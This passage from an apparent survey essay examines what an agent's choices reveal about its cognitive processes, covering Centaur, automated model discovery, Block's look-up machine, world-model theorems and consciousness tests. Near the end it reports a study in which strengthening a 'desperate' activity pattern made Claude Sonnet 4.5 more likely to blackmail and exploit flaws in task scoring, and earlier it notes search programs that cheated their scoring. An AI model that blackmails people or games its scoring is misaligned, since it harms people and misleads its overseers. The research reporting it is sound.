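Likelihood measures how well a model predicts the next choice given the agent's real history. A model can do this well without producing the behaviour under study. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) therefore recommend running the fitted model on the task, with its own choices and their outcomes as its history. They recommend rejecting a model that fails to produce the behaviour, however well it fits. In their survey of about 300 papers, up to 82% of the modelling studies had no such simulations.

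A model can predict an agent's choices well yet fail to reproduce its behaviour. Suppose an agent learns which option is better, adjusts soon after a reversal, and repeats its previous choice on 90% of trials. A model that always repeats the last choice with a probability of 0.9 gives the agent's choices a typical probability of 0.72, well above the 0.5 from guessing. But it predicts this well only because each prediction starts from the agent's actual previous choice. When the model is simulated on its own, it switches options at random about once every ten trials, regardless of the reversal.

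A fitted model can also perform a task better than the agent whose choices it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated a "blind" agent that could not see which of three pictures was on the screen and learned only which of three responses tended to be rewarded. A model that could see the pictures predicted this agent's choices better, per trial, than it predicted the choices of an agent that did see them, because the blind agent's choices were less noisy. When the researchers ran the fitted model on the task, it learned much better than the blind agent had, which showed that it was the wrong model.

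Centaur is a much larger test of the same distinction. Binz and colleagues made it by training Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to predict human choices. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the training data came from about 60,000 people and more than 10 million trials in 160 experiments, and that Centaur predicted choices better than the specialized models for each task. Its creators first presented it as a unified model of human cognition but toned down that claim in the published version.

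*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur could also behave like a participant. In its reversal task, one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted participants' choices in this task better than the original Llama did. When Centaur made the choices itself, however, its reversal was weak and varied widely between runs. In some runs it chose the same option throughout, and in others it chose each option about half the time. The original Llama reversed more clearly.

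In the reversal task, the choices to be predicted came from a simulated value learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 2.5, so only the study's other tasks compare Centaur directly with people. In a bandit task from Centaur's training data, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data, Centaur made more perseverative errors than people and abandoned correct rules more often. A specialized model predicted people's card choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people when it did the task itself.

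Newer versions of Centaur may have improved. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) states that they generate data that are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but that any such simulator needs continual checks against new human data. Repeating the reversal test would be a good check. Even a perfect simulation would not show how people make the choices, which is why Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism.

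### Searching for models automatically

Researchers usually compare a handful of models they devised themselves. A language model can write hundreds more as short programs, and a computer can fit and score each one. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents such a system, called DisCo. Each run generates 200 candidates, and the better ones serve as examples for the next run. DisCo also removes redundant parameters, because two parameters that always rise and fall together cannot be interpreted separately.

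DisCo found models of human choices that had a lower, and therefore better, BIC than the standard ones. In the two-step task, the best standard model had an average BIC of 255 per person, and DisCo's models averaged about 221 when the search started from a standard model. In a reversal task with three options, the BIC fell from 76 to 71 when the search started from a minimal model.

The reversal result is useful mainly because it offers a new explanation for differences between people. The standard model attributes them to separate learning rates for wins and losses. DisCo's model has one learning rate, but the values of unchosen options fade over time. It predicts that the longer people have left an option unchosen, the slower they will be to return to it when it becomes the better one. An experimenter could test this on a language model by using forced choices to control how long each option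 goes untried before a reversal. If the effect appears only when the harness drops old outcomes from the prompt, the harness probably causes the forgetting.

An automated search will also favour programs that exploit any weakness in the scoring. Kwon and colleagues check that each program gives the same output every time and does not use the choice it predicts or any later outcome. When they removed this check and the pruning of parameters from a search on the two-step task, the average BIC fell to 158, with large differences between runs. Some of the programs broke the rules, which may explain part of this large apparent improvement. GeCCo, an earlier system that lets the language model rewrite the code for calculating likelihood, ended with a valid model in only three of five runs on each task. Some of its invalid models used the responses they were meant to predict, and others had choice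 probabilities that did not add up to one.

Choices alone may not show which of several valid models is right. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, ran an automated search for models of people's choices between risky options, with and without transcripts of the people thinking aloud. The models found with transcripts predicted new choices better, and for 69.4% of participants they belonged to a different class from those found without. If the agent is a language model, its written reasoning could likewise suggest candidate models, but researchers would have to choose between them by how well they predict the agent's choices on new trials.

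Another search explains single answers instead of long sequences of choices. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle, asked a language model to edit a few lines so that the program would produce a particular wrong answer, and kept only the edits that reproduced that answer exactly.

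Edited programs reproduced 49% of the human errors analysed and about half of the errors made by open-weight reasoning models. On the original set of training puzzles, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method itself tends to shorten programs, but it shortened those for correct answers by only 5%. People's wrong answers therefore tend to fit simpler rules than the correct one. About 23% of the reproduced errors fitted a program that also solved at least one of the example pairs, which suggests that some people settled for a rule that explained part of the evidence.

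Two different programs typically reproduced a given human error, and some errors had four or more. Suppose one program selects the red object and another selects the largest object, which happens to be red in this puzzle. Both reproduce the error exactly. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that their programs do not describe how a person or a reasoning model arrived at a rule. An experimenter can find out which rule an AI agent used by copying the session and giving the agent a new grid in which the largest object is blue.

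## What choices can and cannot show about cognitive processes

An experimenter can often tell two candidate rules apart by copying a session and changing one detail, but a third rule may also fit the new result. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence is not enough to determine which of several explanations is correct.

### What a finite test leaves open

A test samples an agent's policy only at the histories of choices and outcomes that occur during the test. Any other policy with the same choice probabilities at those histories explains the results equally well, even if it would choose differently after other histories. With two options and two possible outcomes per trial, a 20-trial session follows just one of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences.

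More testing narrows this gap, but choices cannot narrow the gap between the policy and the process behind it. Two programs can compute the same policy by different steps, just as two people can work out 18 × 5 in different ways and both get 90. Even a record of what an agent would do after every history could not distinguish such programs. Ku and colleagues apply to language models the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Choices can reveal the algorithm only if rival algorithms make different errors.

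Changing the reward probabilities in the reversal task can distinguish the Bayesian agent from one with the fixed rule "switch after two losses". When the two options give rewards on 80% and 20% of trials and have a 5% chance of swapping after each trial, a Bayesian agent that is 95% sure of its option switches after two losses in a row, just as the fixed-rule agent does. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% instead, the fixed-rule agent still switches after two losses, but the Bayesian agent switches only after six. Each loss is weaker evidence that it has the worse option, because the better option also loses often. Over the six losses, the Bayesian agent's confidence falls from 95% to 88%, 80%, 71%, 60%, 50.5% and 41%.

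The table adds two more conditions and a fast value learner, which has a learning rate of 0.6 and starts with stored values equal to the payoff rates.

| Payoffs | Chance of a swap per trial | Bayesian agent leaves after | Fixed rule leaves after | Value learner leaves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 5% | 2 losses | 2 losses | 2 losses |
| 80% / 20% | 1% | 3 losses | 2 losses | 2 losses |
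| 70% / 30% | 5% | 3 losses | 2 losses | 1 loss |
| 60% / 40% | 5% | 6 losses | 2 losses | 1 loss |

All three agents behave identically in the first row. As the payoffs move closer together, the Bayesian agent waits longer, while the value learner leaves sooner because it has a smaller difference to overcome. The experimenter has to set the starting belief, for instance by telling the agent that A is better with 95% probability. An agent that relied only on its own wins would never be more than about 87% sure at 60:40, and would leave after four losses.

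Suppose every agent deviates from its strategy on 5% of choices. If an agent stays after its second loss at 60:40, that choice had a probability of 95% under the Bayesian explanation and 5% under the fixed rule. One such session multiplies the odds in favour of the Bayesian explanation by 19, and two multiply them by 361. The original payoffs can also distinguish the two explanations if losses alternate with wins. The Bayesian agent then leaves after the fifth loss, when its confidence drops to 47%, while an agent following the fixed rule never leaves because it never loses twice in a row.

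These results would rule out the fixed rule and this value learner, but not every alternative explanation. An agent that had stored the numbers 2, 3, 3 and 6 for the four conditions would also match the Bayesian column. Testing a fifth condition could distinguish this agent from a Bayesian one, provided it had not stored a number for that condition too.

### Preferring the simpler process

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that psychologists should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His dog Tony learned to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony first lift the latch by accident and then only gradually drop his useless movements. Someone who saw only the finished skill might have thought that Tony understood latches.

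Critics of Morgan's canon, including the philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick, object that a psychologist who always assumes the lower process will never credit an animal with too much, but may often credit it with too little. If the evidence fits both the higher and the lower process, they see no reason to believe in the lower one and think the psychologist can leave the question open.

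With a learned agent, it is also unclear which process is lower. Morgan meant lower on a psychological scale, and nobody has such a scale for neural networks. Program length is one possible substitute. By that standard, the agent with stored numbers is simpler when there are one or two conditions, but it needs another number for each new condition. Bayes' rule stays the same length, so the "higher" process is simpler when there are enough conditions.

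Program length also does not show what training is likely to produce. A rat probably finds it easier to adjust stored values than to follow an explicit rule, but the reverse may be true of a language model, since its training text is full of explicit rules. Morgan's canon is still a useful reminder to test less sophisticated explanations, such as that the agent is repeating its last choice, but it gives no reason to accept one that nobody has tested.

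### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into that time, so Block imagined programmers writing down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types its next line. It could pass the test just by looking up lines that the programmers wrote. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as on what it does, a position he called psychologism.

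Nobody could build Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. This doesn't weaken Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition must also hold for machines that are possible only in principle.

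An experimenter studying an actual agent has to consider whether it is large enough to store a choice for every possible history. Short tests are worse than conversation at ruling this out. In a reversal session of ten trials, there are only 349,525 histories after which the agent must choose, and a modest network could store a choice for each. With 20 trials there are about 367 billion, so storage soon becomes implausible, as it does for conversation.

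Training can also fill in an entry in a look-up table only if it covers that entry's history or a similar one. For this reason, *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) finds Block's objection much less plausible for flexible systems that learn for themselves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers tests that researchers use to show that language models work with internal representations. It argues that passing them is not conclusive evidence of such representations, but makes a pure look-up table highly implausible in the cases it discusses.

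*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends psychological tests of AI against Block by pointing out that they are meant to reveal internal processes. It concedes that some would fail to expose a robot that uses a look-up table. For example, the robot might give the right answers in a false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that another person is mistaken.

A real language model may well retrieve some answers and compute others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life. In practice, an experimenter has to judge whether retrieval could produce the choices in a particular test. Arbitrary payoffs, nonsense words and long sessions make retrieval a less likely explanation.

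### Processes as patterns of behaviour

Block was answering philosophers who thought that internal differences are irrelevant to intelligence if they never affect actual or potential behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a version of a related view, that having a belief or following a rule is just being disposed to act in certain ways across a wide range of situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates his approach with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

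This report defines hypothesis testing only by what an agent chooses and which evidence it seeks. Under this definition, there is no need to distinguish between processes that would produce the same choices in every situation, because they would all count. But Block's machine, which looks up its responses in a stored table, would also count, at least for the hour that its table covers.

A learned agent's dispositions can depend heavily on the prompt. In the tool task, adding one instruction roughly doubled the share of GPT-5.5's calls that went to the reliable group. Neither share represents the agent's disposition in general, so researchers must state which prompts and harnesses a claim about dispositions covers.

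The other difficulty is that agents with the same choices may react differently to further training. Suppose developers train two agents to wait for three losses instead of two in the first row of the table above. An agent with four stored numbers might change only one of them. An agent that uses Bayes' rule might come to assume that swaps are rarer, and would then also wait longer in other rows. A defender of the dispositional view can include reactions to training among the relevant dispositions. But then an experimenter who tests only a frozen agent has not tested all of those dispositions.

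### What broad competence guarantees

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have a model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the probability that each action in each situation leads to each next situation.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, and the probabilities never change. Its policy is deterministic, and for every goal made up of at most n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The true probability P of a transition can then be recovered from the agent's choices with an error of at most

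√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals with 51 steps and 0.02 for goals with 1,001.

In the proof, the agent must commit to a goal before it acts. For example, an agent has to call a lookup tool ten times, and the tool works 70% of the time. Before starting, the agent presses one button to aim for at most k successes or another to aim for more than k. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so for k = 6 a competent agent aims for more than six. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so for k = 7 it aims for at most seven. An ideal agent would switch between k = 6 and k = 7 only if the tool's success rate was between about 65% and 74%. Longer runs of calls narrow this range, and the experimenter never has to ask the agent for an estimate.

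Richens and colleagues also prove that no similar result holds for an agent that only has to bring about the right next state. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices putting any useful limit on the probabilities. Reversal tasks with immediate rewards are close to this case. If an agent always picks the better option, its choices reveal which option is better but not how often either is rewarded.

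The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals. If such an agent sees only part of its environment, it must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. This setting is closer to a reversal task, where the agent cannot see which option is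 currently better. Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions the goals never test.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent is competent enough across all goals. They prove that if an agent of a common type is less than optimal, then for any fixed share of the best possible success, its success will fall below that share on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. An agent might, for instance, model a website's checkout page accurately and its returns page poorly.

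None of this answers Block's argument. A gigantic table with a good action for every goal would satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because anyone could work out the environment's probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly says that an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changed environments, leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

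The theorem assumes far more competence than a few passed tests demonstrate, but making an agent commit to a goal is still useful. In the token experiment, the agent could earn points by aiming for either "at most six" or "more than six" amber tokens from its next ten calls to K. Its choices would show what success rate it acts on, without relying on self-report.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

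Bellot and colleagues ask how well an agent's past choices predict its choices in new circumstances. They assume that the agent maximizes expected reward according to an internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each action in the familiar environment. Even under these assumptions, the agent's choice in new circumstances may be impossible to predict.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, which we can call normal and raised. Their equations imply the following results for every 100 patients:

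| | Normal, recover | Normal, don't recover | Raised, recover | Raised, don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The system should choose treatment 1, which cures 60 patients instead of 40. Now suppose all patients also take a drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The table shows what happens to the 40 who had normal blood pressure anyway, but not how the other 60 would respond to each treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

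Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the table perfectly but differ in what happens once the drug appears. In the first, treatment 1 then cures 80 patients and treatment 0 cures 20, so an agent with this model would choose treatment 1. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40 and treatment 0 cures 80, so an agent with this model would choose treatment 0. Until the drug appears, nobody could tell these agents apart by their choices.

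Past results do set limits. In this example, the advantage of treatment 1 in the agent's model must be at least

P₁(normal, recover) + P₀(normal, don't recover) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are shares of patients under each treatment. This is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so treatment 1 could look worse. But suppose that 90% of patients had normal blood pressure from the start, and that the two shares were 0.8 and 0.7. The minimum would then be +0.5, and the agent would have to choose treatment 1. Prediction works better when the new situation was already common in the old one. Evidence from several environments can tighten the limits further. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour rules out no choice at all.

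The agent may also pursue a goal that only resembles the one the experimenter measures. If 90% of the patients who count as recovered also count as successes by the agent's own standard, the lower limit in the original example drops from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two standards relate, the lower limit is −1, which rules out no possible value.

These limits are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their method sets an agent many goals and works out the effects of the agent's actions, whereas the blood-pressure drug changes something that those actions never changed. Only watching an agent reveals even less. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an unlimited number of observed episodes may not show how much errors in the agent's world model affect its performance, because the uncertainty can be entirely about actions the agent never takes.

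An experimenter who wants to know how an agent behaves at 60:40 should run that condition instead of extrapolating from 80:20. If that condition can't be run, as in some dangerous situations, tests that change several features separately are more useful than many repetitions of one test.

### When the behaviour could be copied

A language model trained on human text may show the signs of a state without being in that state. This problem hardly arises with animals. If an injured animal learns to prefer a place where it received a painkiller, this is some evidence that it was in pain. A language model could behave the same way because its training text describes how people in pain behave. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, a term that does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

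Suppose an animal shows a certain behaviour with a probability of 80% if it has some mental state and 10% if it does not. Someone who initially gives the state a 50% chance should be 89% confident in it after observing the behaviour. If copying makes a language model 70% likely to show the behaviour without the state, the same observation justifies only 53% confidence. The behaviour is then almost worthless as evidence of the state, even though the model displays it just as convincingly.

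Copying is less of a problem for claims about hypothesis testing itself. A model may have learned from troubleshooting threads to check one possible cause at a time. If it does this with an invented machine, and its choices meet the definition, it is testing hypotheses, just as a student can after learning the method from a textbook. The gaming problem affects inferences from choices to something further, such as a human-like mechanism or a feeling. For example, a model that perseverates as often as people do may have learned this from descriptions of people.

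Experimenters can reduce the problem by using schedules that do not appear in any text, or by using Schulz and Scheuber's proposed "told copy", which reads about the training without undergoing it. They can also study agents that have never processed human text. These agents can still find shortcuts, but they cannot take them from descriptions of human behaviour.

### From flexible learning to consciousness

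Some researchers use reversal learning as evidence of consciousness in animals. Birch has proposed that rapid reversal learning belongs to a group of abilities that conscious perception makes easier, and that finding these abilities together in an invertebrate would be evidence that it is conscious. Part of the support comes from a human study by Travers, Frith and Shea (2018), in which cues predicted where a target would appear. The cues affected response times even when people were unaware of them, but when the cues' meaning reversed, people adapted only if they had seen the cues consciously.

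Quick reversal is weak evidence of consciousness in AI. The Bayesian agent needs only two lines of algebra to reverse quickly, and few people would call that algebra conscious. Supporters can reply that the argument relies on a group of abilities, and on animals whose brains evolved under similar pressures to ours, but neither point helps much with a learned agent. Developers can train it on each ability separately, and its similarity to us may come from training on text that people wrote.

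Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, shows that task performance may reveal little about the mechanisms that matter in theories of consciousness. Phua built small agents with parts modelled on these theories, and states that the agents are not conscious. Someone who scored only the agent's choices would have missed the effect of disabling its self-model, the part that monitored its internal state. Task performance stayed largely intact, but the agent's confidence no longer reflected whether it was right.

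The study also tried an internal marker from brain research, the complexity of a system's response to a disturbance, which is higher in people who are awake than in people under anaesthesia. Agents built to share information across the system scored lower than simpler agents, although one might expect the opposite because one theory of consciousness emphasizes such sharing. The experiments used at most 20 training runs per condition, but they illustrate that internal markers may not transfer from brains to AI either.

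Many scientists take it as a sign of feeling when animals return to places where they received cocaine or morphine, because the drugs have no nutritional value. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a simple artificial agent with three competing needs that can show a similar preference, although its behaviour is entirely deterministic. They rest their case on the agent's design rather than on this behaviour. They ask whether the design includes what they consider the function of feeling, which is to register how well the agent is meeting its most urgent need when it is uncertain what to do.

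The agent does not use language, so it cannot have copied the preference from human text. However, the researchers built it according to their own theory of feeling, so finding the structure the theory calls for is not independent evidence for the theory. Critics who reject the theory can accept all the findings about the agent and still deny that it feels anything.

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organization, from its behaviour to its relationship with its surroundings, without committing to one theory. Users of their framework assign a probability to each level being decisive and assess the evidence at each. In illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and much of the difference came from which level the user considered decisive. Another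 reversal experiment would not settle which level is decisive, because it would add evidence only about behaviour and perhaps about computation.

### What internal evidence adds

Evidence from inside an agent can distinguish processes that produce the same choices. For a trained network, researchers mostly use probing and intervention. A probe is a classifier that predicts a variable from the network's activity, like the ones that identified the hidden context in the nonsense-word test. In an intervention, researchers change the activity and observe how the agent's behaviour changes.

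Zeng and Wang's results showed that a network can contain such information without using it to choose. Richens and colleagues add that it may be unclear whether the agent's network contains the model of the world or the trained probe supplies part of it. However, probes may find knowledge that the team's own method misses because the agent plans with it too badly for it to show in the agent's choices.

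The alternating wins and losses described earlier could help to show whether an agent tracks a belief or counts consecutive losses. The Bayesian belief is 79% after the first loss in that sequence and 47% after the fifth, but the count is one both times. The experimenter can save a session at each point and copy some of the activity from the later session into the earlier one. If the agent then switches options, something other than the count must have changed its choice, and a belief is a good candidate. If the agent doesn't switch, the experimenter may have copied the wrong activity, so this result is weaker evidence.

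Even when an intervention changes behaviour, the result needs interpretation. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines three studies that claim to have found functional counterparts of pleasant and unpleasant feelings in language models. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activity for 171 emotions by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about them. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks, so the pattern affects behaviour. But the same patterns were active for the model's own replies, the user's emotions and characters in stories. Williams argues that other explanations remain possible, for example that the model is representing an emotion that suits the text or playing a role.

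In another of these studies, Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. Probes of the models' activity predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as a model fitted to the answers themselves (84.6%). Ren and colleagues took this to show that the preferences are more than an artefact of the output text. But any network must contain information that determines its answer just before giving it, so the probes would probably work whether the answer came from a feeling, a judgement about the conversation or a guess about what a happy assistant would say.

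Behaviour is needed to choose between interpretations of an agent's internal activity. In the reversal task, the activity that made the agent switch might represent its belief about which option is better, or only its readiness to try something else. If it represents a belief, copying it into another run should also change which option the agent bets on when it can bet without switching, and more losses should be needed to produce the same activity at 60:40 than at 80:20. If it represents readiness to switch, copying it should make the agent leave even an option that it has just been told is better.
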